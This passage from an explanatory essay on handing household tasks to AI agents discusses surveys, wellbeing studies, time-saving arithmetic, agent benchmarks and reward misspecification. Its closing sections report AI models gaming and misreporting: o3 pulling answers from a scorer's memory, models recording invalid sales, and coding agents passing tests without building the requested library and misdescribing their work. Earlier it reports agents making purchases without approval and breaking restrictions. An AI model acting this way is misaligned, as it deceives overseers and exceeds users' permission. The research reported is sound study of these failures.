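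The general public seems more reluctant. Anthropic (2026) reported a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, carried out in November and December 2025 and weighted to match the population. For most of the 14 kinds of work task it covered, a majority wanted no AI involvement in their own job. Even for research and data analysis, nearly half wanted none, although 75% thought AI was at least as good as people at research. Some of this reluctance may come from attachment to the work, but 64% of respondents were worried about AI taking jobs, and people were more willing to involve AI in tasks they thought it did well. Unlike the workers in the Stanford study by Shao and colleagues, the survey's respondents were not asked to imagine a system that could do the whole task.

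Neither survey asked what people wanted the freed time for. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, from March 2026, comes closer. In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its Claude chatbot to an interview with a version of Claude, which asked set questions and followed up on the answers. 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. One question was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude then sorted each person's answer into a single main category.

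| What people most wanted from AI | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Professional excellence: leaving routine tasks to AI to do more meaningful work | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation: personal growth, emotional support, better health | 13.7% |
| Life management: help with schedules and organisation | 13.5% |
| Time freedom: more time for family, friends, hobbies and rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
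| Societal transformation, such as cures for diseases | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

Many people first talked about productivity, then described other goals when the interviewer asked what it would make possible for them. Someone who wanted AI to handle their emails, for instance, turned out to want more time with their family. An office worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A respondent in Germany complained that AI "should be cleaning windows and emptying the dishwasher so I can paint".

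Other respondents described what happens when AI takes over a first-person task. One in South Korea got excellent grades by using AI's answers but felt they had learned little. When asked what could go wrong, 16.3% of people mentioned losing skills or the ability to think for themselves, and 11.7% mentioned losing meaning or creativity.

The 11.1% for time freedom is a rough figure because each person counts only once, and a parent who wants AI to run the family calendar so that evenings are free could fall under either life management or time freedom. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit somewhere in the interview. The questions also partly explain the shift from productivity to family, since most people will eventually mention the people they love if an interviewer keeps asking what something is for. Anthropic does not say how many answers shifted this way.

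The interviewees already used Claude and chose to take part, and Anthropic acknowledges that such people may be more positive about AI than others. Claude conducted the interviews and classified the answers, so it could have steered people towards talking about family and also interpreted their answers as being about family. The interviews are better evidence that people have goals beyond the task they mention than of how common each goal is.

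### Losing work and paying to avoid it

Studies of what happens when people stop doing tasks appear to conflict. People who lose their jobs tend to become unhappy, while people who pay others to do their chores tend to be slightly happier.

When the mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed, both women and men lost their jobs. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel described the women as unpaid rather than unemployed, because they still had households to run. On the village street, the men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often. Housework gave the women's days some structure, but most still wanted to go back to the mill, and not only for the wages. In *Employment and Unemployment* (1982), Jahoda argued that besides pay, a job gives people a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, a position in society and regular activity.

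Later studies confirm that unemployment is bad for people on average. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined more than 300 studies and found that unemployed people had worse mental health than employed people by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.51). At that difference, a randomly chosen unemployed person would have worse mental health than a randomly chosen employed person about 64% of the time. Poor mental health can also cause people to lose their jobs, but the studies that followed people over time found that their mental health got worse after they lost work and better once they found it again. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed German men over several years and found that when they became unemployed, their life satisfaction fell by far more than the loss of income could explain.

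Losing the tasks may be only a small part of the harm of unemployment. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, Knabe and colleagues (2010) asked employed and unemployed Germans how they had felt during each part of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt worse than employed people during similar activities. But they felt about as good over the whole day, because they spent the working hours on things more pleasant than work. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement, although their days hardly changed. Presumably it helped that nobody expected them to have a job any more.

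In *Buying time promotes happiness*, Whillans, Dunn and colleagues (2017) surveyed people in four countries. The 28.2% who spent money on saving time, for example by hiring a cleaner, were more satisfied with life than the others by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24). People who can afford a cleaner may be happier for other reasons, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 60 working adults in Vancouver 40 Canadian dollars on each of two weekends, to be spent on saving time one weekend and on a material purchase the other (described in Whillans and West, 2022, *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*). Participants were in a better mood and less stressed after spending the money on saving time, but the experiment was small and measured only how they felt shortly afterwards.

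A larger survey found a weaker link between buying time and happiness. In *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, Lok and Dunn (2022) analysed answers from 15,545 Americans who had applied for a loan from the same company, most of whom were living from one pay cheque to the next. Those who bought time were happier on average by a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.10), so a randomly chosen buyer would be happier than a randomly chosen non-buyer about 53 times in 100. The difference for giving to charity was twice as large. Within each income bracket, the link with buying time was too weak to distinguish from chance.

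The strongest test of whether outsourcing chores improves wellbeing found no benefit. Whillans and West randomly assigned working mothers in Kibera, a poor settlement near Nairobi, to receive vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, the same value in cash, or nothing, for three weeks. The mothers did about 40 hours of paid work and 40 of unpaid work a week. The vouchers clearly reduced their unpaid work, but among the 1,070 who completed the study, wellbeing, stress and conflict at home improved by about the same amount in all three groups. Saving time may do little on its own for someone who earns a dollar or two a day. The researchers also chose which services the vouchers covered, and these may not have matched the chores the mothers most wanted to give up.

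These findings are compatible because the people studied gave up different things, and only some chose to. The people of Marienthal lost their wages, workmates and position all at once, without choosing to. Someone who hires a cleaner keeps all of these and gives up only a few hours of a task they probably dislike. Even then, guilt about handing over the task can undermine the benefit, as Whillans found in her 2017 doctoral thesis, *Exchanging cents for seconds*. She also told Harvard Magazine (*Cashing Out For Happiness*) that paying for cooking and cleaning can be culturally difficult in Canada and the United States because people like to pretend they can do it all.

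None of these studies involved an agent that decides for itself what to take over. The evidence suggests a small benefit at most if Ana picks the chores. If the agent picks them without knowing which ones she dislikes, she loses the main safeguard people have when they hire a cleaner, which is choosing what to hand over.

### What a description of the result leaves out

Suppose Ana tells the agent what she needs on Sunday: lunch for three at two o'clock, stuffed peppers, not much salt, under 25 euros. Her neighbour could give the same description. The neighbour wants the meal delivered hot, while Ana wants raw peppers to cook herself. More detail about the meal would not help the agent tell them apart, because they want the same meal and differ only in whether they want to cook it.

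Ana's description of the result would be enough if it specified a lunch that she has cooked herself. But an agent can add that detail only if it already knows what cooking the lunch means to her, which is the information that was missing.

Ana's past behaviour would not settle the matter either. She has cooked on most Wednesdays and Sundays for years. Records of what she bought and when she was at home would look much the same for both days, although on Wednesdays she cooks because somebody has to.

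Ana can easily tell the agent to leave the Sunday lunch to her. She is less likely to think of mentioning the Wednesday dinners, which her son has started helping with by grating the cheese. She will notice an undone chore that evening and ask for help, but if the agent takes over those dinners, she may be glad of the rest and not realise for years that her son never learned to cook.

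## When a machine must know what a person is after

Ana's dishwasher and robot vacuum have saved her time for years without any model of her goals, so automation in general doesn't require a model of what people want. Step 3 of the argument avoids this objection only because it is limited to machines with discretion. That leaves open how much discretion a machine can have before it needs a model, and how often today's agents fail because they misread what people want.

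### Why a dishwasher needs no model of Ana

A dishwasher works equally well for different users because people have already made the decisions that depend on a user's goals. Its designers chose the result, clean and unbroken dishes, which almost every buyer wants. Ana, who owns one, decides when to run it and which dishes to leave out, such as her grandmother's glasses, which she washes by hand. The machine may adjust the water or the length of the rinse, but Ana's goals don't affect how it should do so.

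The designers needed some idea of what people want, but only once, for all their customers. The machine they built would behave the same way if Ana's goals were different, so it has no model of her by the test set out at the start.

Whether a machine needs a model of the person depends on how many of its choices ought to differ from one person to the next, not on how many choices it makes. A satnav compares thousands of routes, but once drivers have entered a destination, most want the fastest route, and those who would rather avoid tolls can tick a box. A food agent replacing an out-of-stock yoghurt considers far fewer options, but it needs to know more about the customer, because two people who ordered the same pot may want different replacements.

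### From the dishes to the whole household

On that measure, Ana could hand over jobs with more and more discretion:

| Job | What Ana settles | What the machine chooses | What it needs to know about her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washing the dishes | What goes in, when, and on which programme | Details of the wash | Nothing |
| Shopping from her list | Products and amounts | Shop, brand, replacements | Why she wants an item, if it is out of stock |
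| Planning the week's meals | How many dinners, perhaps a budget | Dishes, ingredients, variety | Tastes, health, how much she minds waste |
| Taking care of the food | Almost nothing | All of the above, and which tasks to take over | Also what cooking means to her |
| Running the household | Almost nothing | How to divide money and time between food, school, repairs and rest | Also how she ranks her goals when they conflict |

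An agent first needs a model of what Ana wants when it chooses replacements. Fruit yoghurt would do for her son's breakfast but ruin a marinade, and her list doesn't show which the yoghurt is for. An agent without a model can still leave the item off, which is usually only a small inconvenience to her.

Meal planning has no such fallback, because every plan involves some trade-off between salt, cost and variety. An agent that knows nothing about Ana will make the trade-off that suits an average household. If it runs the whole household, it also has to weigh food against everything else, and it can't work out from her tastes whether to spend this week's spare 60 euros on a plumber or on a birthday lunch for her mother.

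Supplying that information can take more time than the agent would save. Jesse Levey, who runs a start-up near San Francisco, tried to have Muse, Meta's personal agent, manage his three children's activities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. He began typing in a typical week but gave up because the details were scattered across group chats and perhaps 65 apps. When he asked Claude for a more powerful agent, it suggested hiring a part-time household manager and warned that building an AI version would take months of his attention. A chatbot's advice is weak evidence of what agents can do, but Levey had already seen how much he would have to explain.

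People seem to hand over more control in some kinds of task than in others. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used an AI system to classify how much control the user kept in each of 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot. Claude worked with little or no human input in 58.7% of conversations about making presentations and 53.3% of those about converting documents, but in only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. This fits the idea that people keep control where the right answer depends on them. But people may also keep control over medical questions because mistakes about someone's health are harder to fix than mistakes in a slide deck, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

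### What the agent saves after its costs

Ana can always reduce the agent's discretion by writing longer instructions. If she listed every meal and ingredient, an agent with no model of her could do the shopping. Those instructions take time to write, though, and a formula can show whether the agent still saves her any:

Net time saved = T − (s + c + p × r)

T is the time Ana would take to do the task herself, s is the time she spends specifying what she wants, and c is the time she spends checking the result. p is the chance that the agent fails and r is the time a repair takes, so p × r is the average time spent on repairs. Suppose the weekly shop takes an hour and a repair takes 40 minutes.

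| Agent | s | c | p | Net minutes saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middling | 5 | 10 | 1/3 | 60 − (5 + 10 + 13.3) ≈ 32 |
| Poor | 10 | 25 | 0.6 | 60 − (10 + 25 + 24) = 1 |
| Good | 2 | 5 | 0.1 | 60 − (2 + 5 + 4) = 49 |

The minutes are invented, but the failure rates are similar to reported ones. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work*, surveyed workers report that more than a third of their AI sessions fail outright. Claude Sonnet 5 failed about 61% of the phone tasks in *iPrefBench*, the test of incomplete requests described earlier. Annica Benning, a communications professional quoted by Mint, said her personal agent works perfectly 90% of the time. These figures measure different things, and the *iPrefBench* tasks were designed to be difficult.

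Step 3's warning that specifying and checking can use up the savings applies to the poor agent but not to the middling one, which fails one time in three and still saves Ana half an hour. The saving disappears when the failure rate p reaches (T − s − c) / r. For the poor agent this is 25/40, or 0.625, just above its failure rate. The middling agent could fail every time and still save her five minutes, because a repair takes less time than shopping from scratch. If she discovers the mistake at six in the evening with a hungry child to feed, r could be much higher.

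A better model of Ana lowers s, since she no longer has to mention the onions every week. It also lowers the part of p that comes from misreading what she wants. It lowers c only if she has grounds to trust the agent more, because if she can't tell that it has improved, she will check it just as carefully. Failures such as getting stuck at the checkout become rarer only if the agent becomes more competent. The repair time depends mostly on when she notices the mistake and whether she can undo it, so permissions and reversible actions help to reduce it.

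The possible gain from a better model is therefore limited. If half of the middling agent's failures came from misreading what Ana wants, eliminating them would save her just under 7 minutes a week. If she no longer had to give instructions, she would save another 5. Any further savings would have to come from less checking.

Building the model also takes time. Three hours of teaching the agent about the household averages about three and a half minutes a week over a year, which is little if the lessons last. But her son's tastes will change, and someone has to notice when the agent's model is out of date. The blogger rogueliketheory argues in *Work's not the problem* that even taking in the experience of being badly served by automation is work.

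Asking a question adds to the time s but can reduce p, the chance of failure. If a failure takes 40 minutes to repair, a one-minute question is worth asking when it lowers p by more than 2.5 percentage points. Methods for choosing which question to ask use this kind of comparison.

### How much time people spend supervising AI

A survey of 6,000 full-time computer workers in the United States, Britain and Australia suggests that the work counted in the formula takes up a lot of time in office jobs. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI saves these workers about 11 hours a week. They also spend 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", the researchers' term for work that includes giving the AI context, supervising and correcting its output, and switching between tools, according to Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026). Apart from the switching,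 these tasks correspond roughly to s, c and p × r.

The 11 hours are probably a gross figure, with supervision time not yet subtracted. Glean's *AI has arrived at work. The organizational impact hasn't* describes the 6.4 hours of supervision as coming "alongside" the 11 saved. Carey (2026), in *Report Finds AI Is Saving Workers 12 Hours a Week*, likewise treats about 6.3 hours of supervision as part of the 12 hours that British workers said they saved. Newport, in *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken*, cites an interview in which Rebecca Hinds, who leads the research, said workers don't count all the time they spend waiting for agents. The net saving is about 4.6 hours a week if workers subtracted none of the supervision from the 11 hours, and more if some had already subtracted part of it.

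Even 4.6 hours is more than four times what Danish workers reported in Humlum and Vestergaard's study. The newer figure is also based on workers' own estimates, and it comes from an institute owned by Glean, which sells software that gives AI access to a firm's information. Glean reports that 35% of workers whose AI lacked context had to clean up its output at least weekly, compared with 24% of other workers. That finding supports Glean's sales pitch, and firms that organise their information well probably differ in other ways too.

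The survey is also only indirect evidence for step 3. The missing context was often a document or a fact about the company, so the AI could have understood what the worker wanted but lacked the information it needed to do it. Some supervision is also worth doing regardless, as Glean acknowledges. For example, reading a contract before signing it off is part of a lawyer's job, whoever drafted it.

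### Misread goals, missing permission and incompetence

An agent's failure supports step 3 only if a better understanding of what the person wanted would have prevented it. Some failures happen because the agent did something it had no permission to do, even if the person might have liked the result. Others happen because the agent couldn't achieve a goal that was clear.

In one mishap with a personal agent in autumn 2026, a user named Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked her agent, from the start-up Instinct, to suggest alternatives. Mint reports that the agent sent her a link to approve its choice, then bought a bikini without her approval because purchases with store credit bypassed the approval step. The agent may have judged her taste well, but it lacked permission to buy, and a rule that covered store credit would have stopped the purchase.

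The same agent booked Benning a dinner in New York on a night when she had other plans. She had to get it to cancel and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of 50 dollars a head. The agent already had information about her plans but did not use it when making the booking. Although this looks like a misread goal, since she presumably wanted dinners that fitted around the rest of her trip, collecting more data about her would not have helped.

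Other cases in the report were mostly incompetence. An agent posted the bank balances of Shane Mac, a chief executive, on his company's Slack because it had confused chat groups with similar names. Muse merged two children with the same first name into one guest when it organised a birthday party. The users' goals were clear in both cases, although Mac also blamed an ambiguous instruction.

Companies have long used people to handle this kind of failure. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* describes a test in which Meta let human contractors take over phone calls that Muse couldn't complete. One insurer had repeatedly hung up on the agent after recognising that the caller was an AI. In 2019, 15% of the calls that Google's Duplex system began by itself needed a person to step in. When a journalist asked Perplexity's shopping agent for toothpaste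 in 2024, the first order failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, which even a perfect model of the customer would not have prevented.

Shao and colleagues' conversation study gives some idea of how common each kind of failure is, which press stories can't do. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. They traced 38.6% of these cases to the model, mostly because it made things up or couldn't do what the user asked. Another 19.4% came from the user, nearly always through an incomplete request. In the remaining 42.0%, an incomplete request led the model to misinterpret the user, and the problems compounded.

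Incomplete requests therefore played a part in about 61% of the friction, or 30% of all conversations. The share that supports step 3 is at most this large, because many of these requests lacked material rather than a goal, and users often recovered by pasting in text or code that the model couldn't open. Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction, but didn't always succeed. When they corrected the misunderstanding directly, for example, 61.8% of cases ended productively.

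The study left out Anthropic's agent products, and an agent's mistakes may be harder to catch. A chatbot user sees each answer as it arrives and can correct it immediately, whereas Benning learned about the bikini from an order confirmation.

### Tests with incomplete requests

Several tests reproduce such problems with agents and simulated users. In *UserBench* (2025), a simulated traveller starts with a vague request and reveals preferences only indirectly, either when the agent asks about them or after several turns without progress. *π-Bench* (2026) extends the idea to long projects, where an agent can sometimes infer an unstated requirement from earlier sessions. Three tests from October 2026 are more useful for classifying failures, because they separate what an agent did from whether it did what the user wanted.

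Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 tasks for agents that type computer commands, such as transcribing audio or setting access rights on a folder. They made one kind of information in the instructions vague, or removed it, at a time. Agents completed 77% of the tasks with full instructions, 26% when the goal was unclear, and 14% when it was missing. When the researchers left the restrictions on what agents were allowed to do out of the instructions, completion was 77.5%, but every completed run broke at least one of them.

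The drop when the goal is missing supports step 3, although nobody would expect an agent to finish a task it didn't know. The drop also overstates the harm, because runs in which the agent stopped to ask a question counted as incomplete. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering those questions would have raised completion from 14% to 38%. Answers would have helped much less with missing restrictions, which are a problem of permission, because agents rarely asked about them. An agent without permission finishes the job anyway, so its user is less likely to find out than when an agent lacks a goal and tends to get stuck.

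*iPrefBench* provides the clearest support for step 3. Its agents mostly fell short on the personal details. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, got 76.3% of these details right when the user's history contained the answer, and 51.3% when it could only find out by asking. It asked for only about 44% of the details it could not find in the history. Some agents noticed that a detail was missing and guessed. Others did not recognise that there was a choice to make, and booked a trip on whatever dates the app had filled in.

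More information about the user solved only part of the problem. With no history, the Qwen3.8-27B model got 35% of the inferable details right. Fifty relevant past events raised this to 63%, and the full history didn't raise it further. But the agent also asked about fewer of the details it couldn't infer from the history, 21% instead of 34%. Similarly, an agent with a longer record of Ana's shopping might learn about the onions but be less likely to ask whether her mother is coming this Sunday.

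Telling agents to clear up ambiguities before they started helped more. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, although more than half of its questions were unnecessary. If each failure took 40 minutes to repair, this improvement would save nearly six minutes per task on average, so the extra questions would save time overall if answering them took less than that. The gain might be smaller in real life because the researchers chose answers that differed from the apps' defaults where possible, which made guessing fail more often. All the tasks also concerned one simulated person.

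In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found much less evidence that agents fail because they lack information about the user. They had a language model rewrite the request for each of 74 web tasks in the voices of four different people, such as an expert or a retired person. Nine agents met an average of 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten ones. Nearly a third of the requirements went unmet even when the instructions were complete.

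A rewritten request scored lower than the original in 1,230 cases. In 17.1% of them, the agent missed only requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user asked for and still got something wrong. In another 11.2%, it stopped early because the user wanted to review the work first, which the scoring counted as a failure. An agent that inferred everything its users left unsaid would therefore have avoided only a minority of the lower scores.

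Some of the 59.9% may still be misread goals. One simulated user asked for a simple dinner from a supermarket's two-for-one offers, and the agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. The suggestion met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it two out of five. An agent can act on every word of a request like this without understanding what kind of dinner the person wanted.

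Li and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, a profile of each user. With the profile, the model met slightly fewer requirements on tasks that involved finding information, and any improvement on tasks that involved taking action was too small to distinguish from chance. Making the agent ask at least one question didn't help either. These results count against the idea that an agent will serve people better simply because it knows more about them. They count less against step 3, because the profiles described things like age, income and reading habits, and the scoring still used the original instructions. From such a profile, Ana's agent would learn that she works full time and has a son, but not that she wants Sunday's peppers raw.

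## Writing down a goal so that a machine can pursue it

An agent given a profile of Ana has to work out what she wants. She or the company that built the agent could instead state what it should pursue, which is called value specification. The most exact way to do this is with a *reward function*, a formula that gives every outcome a number. Developers then build or train the agent to make that number as large as possible.

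Suppose the developers give each weekly order 200 points, minus one for every euro spent and five for every hour until delivery. An order that costs 90 euros and arrives in four hours scores 90, and one that costs 70 euros and arrives in two hours scores 120. An empty order scores highest, at 200, because it costs nothing and takes no time. If the developers require enough calories for two people, the highest-scoring order becomes mostly rice and cooking oil. They could add vitamins, variety and a limit on salt, and the formula would still leave out the onions and the Sunday lunch. Each correction rules out some bad orders, and the machine then picks the highest-scoring order that remains.

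This happened when OpenAI rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The program learned to circle a few targets, collecting points without ever finishing the race. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that such gaps between the formula and the goal are routine and largely unavoidable, and compare them to the gaps in contracts between people.

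### How contracts work despite their gaps

In economic theory, a complete contract sets out what a hired person will receive for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars looks complete, but the parties probably don't expect the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

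Most of the reasons for these gaps apply to reward functions too. Ana can't foresee every situation, such as her fridge breaking down the day before a delivery, and listing the ones she can foresee takes time. Some of what she cares about is hard to describe or measure, such as whether Sunday lunch was a happy one. She may also deliberately leave some things open because she will know more later.

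Contracts still work because people don't rely on the written terms alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock the vase over, because it is rewarded only for moving boxes. A person paid only to move boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that a court or her employer could make her pay for it, she might lose the job, and she would feel ashamed. The law and shared customs in effect add a term about vases to her contract.

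They think programming a community's customs into the robot would not solve the problem, because the right action depends so much on the situation. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, unless those people consider the vase sacred. They suggest that AI systems will instead need a way to consult outside norms, as the person carrying boxes does.

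Contract theory also suggests that rewarding only what is easy to measure can make things worse. Teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, if nobody can score how pleasant Ana's dinners are, a strong reward for low prices may make the dinners less pleasant.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

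*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out mathematically when an incomplete goal becomes harmful. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes depend on shared, limited resources, so they can't all keep increasing. The machine is given a proxy goal that counts only some of the attributes, and it keeps raising its score on that proxy for as long as it can.

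Their first result is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could reduce a missing attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

Suppose Ana's household has 12 units of effort a week to divide among price, speed, taste and eating together. The true value to Ana is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so each extra unit put into one of them adds less than the one before. The proxy includes only price and speed.

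| Price, speed, taste, eating together | Proxy | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2.83 | 6.83 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 6.93 |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4.00 | 6.83 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 4.47 | 6.47 |
| 6, 6, 0, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The first step helps Ana because she was neglecting price and speed. Each later step raises the proxy but makes her worse off. The last step accounts for about three-quarters of the fall from the peak because it removes what was left of the good taste and the shared meals.

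Stopping at the second row would be best for her, but she couldn't tell that from the proxy column. She would have to check something the proxy leaves out, such as whether dinners have become dull. Stopping early also helps only if the proxy happens to count what she was neglecting. If she had started with three units of each, even the first step would have hurt her.

The harm in this example depends mainly on the fixed total, because any gain in price or speed has to come from taste or eating together. In practice, the agent might find a shop that sells the same tomatoes for less, which would lower Ana's bill without making the meals worse. The harm starts once the agent runs out of such improvements. It also depends on the square roots. If the true value were simply the number of units, it would be 12 in every row and Ana wouldn't mind how the agent divided them.

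Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main result is that the person's loss can be arbitrarily large if two further conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for her, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh all the gains. Ana's example doesn't meet the second condition, since taste and eating together can't fall below zero and her true value can't fall below 4.90. If the proxy left out food safety, she could lose much more.

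One remedy they consider is for the machine to keep every missing attribute at its current level, so that raising a suitable proxy can't harm the person. But for Ana, this would also rule out the improvement. With taste and eating together each fixed at four units, only four units remain for price and speed, and two of each is already the best split.

Another remedy is for the person to keep updating the proxy to count whatever matters most to her at the moment. In the first row, an extra bit of price or speed is worth more to Ana than an extra bit of taste, so a proxy of price and speed serves her well for a while. By the second row all four matter equally, and she should stop the agent or change its goal. Updating the proxy works only if the machine changes things slowly enough for her to react and doesn't waste what it takes from the other attributes. It also requires her to know what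 matters most to her, and the proxy was supposed to save her from working that out each week.

### Goodhart's law

The example illustrates Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and others that almost no proxy is immune to this kind of failure.

The severity of the failure depends on the proxy's errors. Suppose the agent chooses recipes by their star ratings, and each rating is the recipe's quality plus some error. If recipes differ greatly in quality and the errors are small, the top-rated recipe will be a good one. But if a few mediocre recipes have hundreds of fake reviews, a search through thousands of recipes will mostly turn up those few. The harder the agent searches for high ratings, the more the errors determine which recipe it chooses for Ana.

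Maier, Maier and David (2025) write in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that pursuing a proxy for a goal further may stay useful, become useless or become harmful, depending on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. They argue that nobody can tell in advance where the harm will begin, because that would require a formula for the true goal. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems.

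The mathematical results behind their argument cover only particular kinds of distribution, so the claim that the harmful case is a plausible default is a judgement, though a reasonable one. Like Wiener's warning, the argument applies mainly to systems that people could no longer correct, whereas Ana can still correct the agent by telling it to spend more after a few dull dinners.

### Describing the goal in plain language

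Ana would write something like "weekday dinners for two, around 130 euros a week, go easy on the salt, and don't waste food if you can help it" rather than a formula. "Go easy" has no exact meaning, but a person would know roughly what to do.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, wrote that AI systems would probably not be able to resolve ambiguities by common sense. In their example, a man getting ready for a party at 11 p.m. tells his phone to "call Jon", meaning his brother Jonathan, but the phone calls and wakes his boss. A current language model that could see his contacts would have a good chance of choosing the brother.

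In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made values easier to specify than some researchers had expected. He was responding to writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that had long warned about badly specified goals. One of them, Nate Soares, had illustrated the problem with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. Developers could therefore ask a model like GPT-4 to judge an outcome instead of writing a formula.

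This solves much of the problem of the vase, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains many of the norms that fill the gaps in contracts. Nobody has to tell Ana's agent that an empty order is unacceptable. But the agent still needs personal details, which were the main weakness in *iPrefBench*.

Plain language also makes the goal easier to correct. Ana can read her description and add a line about Sundays, but she would struggle to work out how a new term in a formula would change the menus. The drawback is that two models, or two versions of the same model, may interpret "go easy on the salt" differently, and she won't know which interpretation she has until the food arrives.

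### Knowing a goal and being trained to pursue it

The person carrying boxes knows that she shouldn't break the vase and has reasons to care. A language model can have the same knowledge without acting on it, because its behaviour depends on what its training rewarded. MIRI's research agenda, which Barnett quotes, compares this to the way people keep using contraception after learning that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. Barnett accepts that GPT-4's good judgement doesn't show that it cares about human values. He claims that writing down the goal has become easier, which leaves open whether a machine will pursue it.

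In Korinek and Balwit's account of delegation, a person has to work out her goal and convey it to the machine, which then has to turn it into the right actions. Language models have made conveying the goal much easier, but recent tests show that they can still fail at the last step.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives some clear examples. In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a calculation, but the model wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Unlike the boat-racing program, which had no information that its designers wanted it to finish the race, o3 could identify what its users wanted.

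On another task, telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the problem in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. METR found such behaviour in only 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, although it may have missed some cases. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on a second set, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring formula in that set. On some tasks, o3 consistently claimed that its actions were what the user wanted, so it could not correctly state the goal in every case.

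*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a customer service agent had to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers checked whether it left the link out more often for angry customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they tested exploited its instructions at least sometimes in most settings. Telling models not to do this reduced it substantially but didn't eliminate it.

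They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further with rewards, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The second model exploited its instructions more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The extra training probably didn't make the models worse at understanding what people want, so the increase points to what the training rewarded. But part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the original models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. The researchers also designed the settings to offer a temptation, and newer models have since replaced those they tested.

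Both studies involve a flaw in the scoring or a reward for breaking the rules. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found a similar failure with a fair test. They asked coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a set of parts that other programmers can reuse. A correct library would have passed all 222 tests.

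In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests but not read the test code, and 11 runs scored 221 or 222. But the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In seven of these runs, the agent wrote some or all of the working code into the page and left the matching parts of the library unused or missing. When the researchers disabled one unused part, the score didn't change. One agent reported that it had delivered standalone parts when it had produced no library.

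The instructions asked for reusable parts in every run. Without the tests, the same models had built what was asked for, so they had presumably understood the request. The tests then drew their work away from the reusable parts, which the tests didn't measure, much as test scores can draw teachers away from what isn't tested. In half of the runs with tests, the instructions added that the tests were an aid, not the goal. With this wording, the Claude agent built a working library in all three of its runs, but the GPT agent failed to in both runs where it used the tests. Ma and colleagues studied only one task and two agents, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

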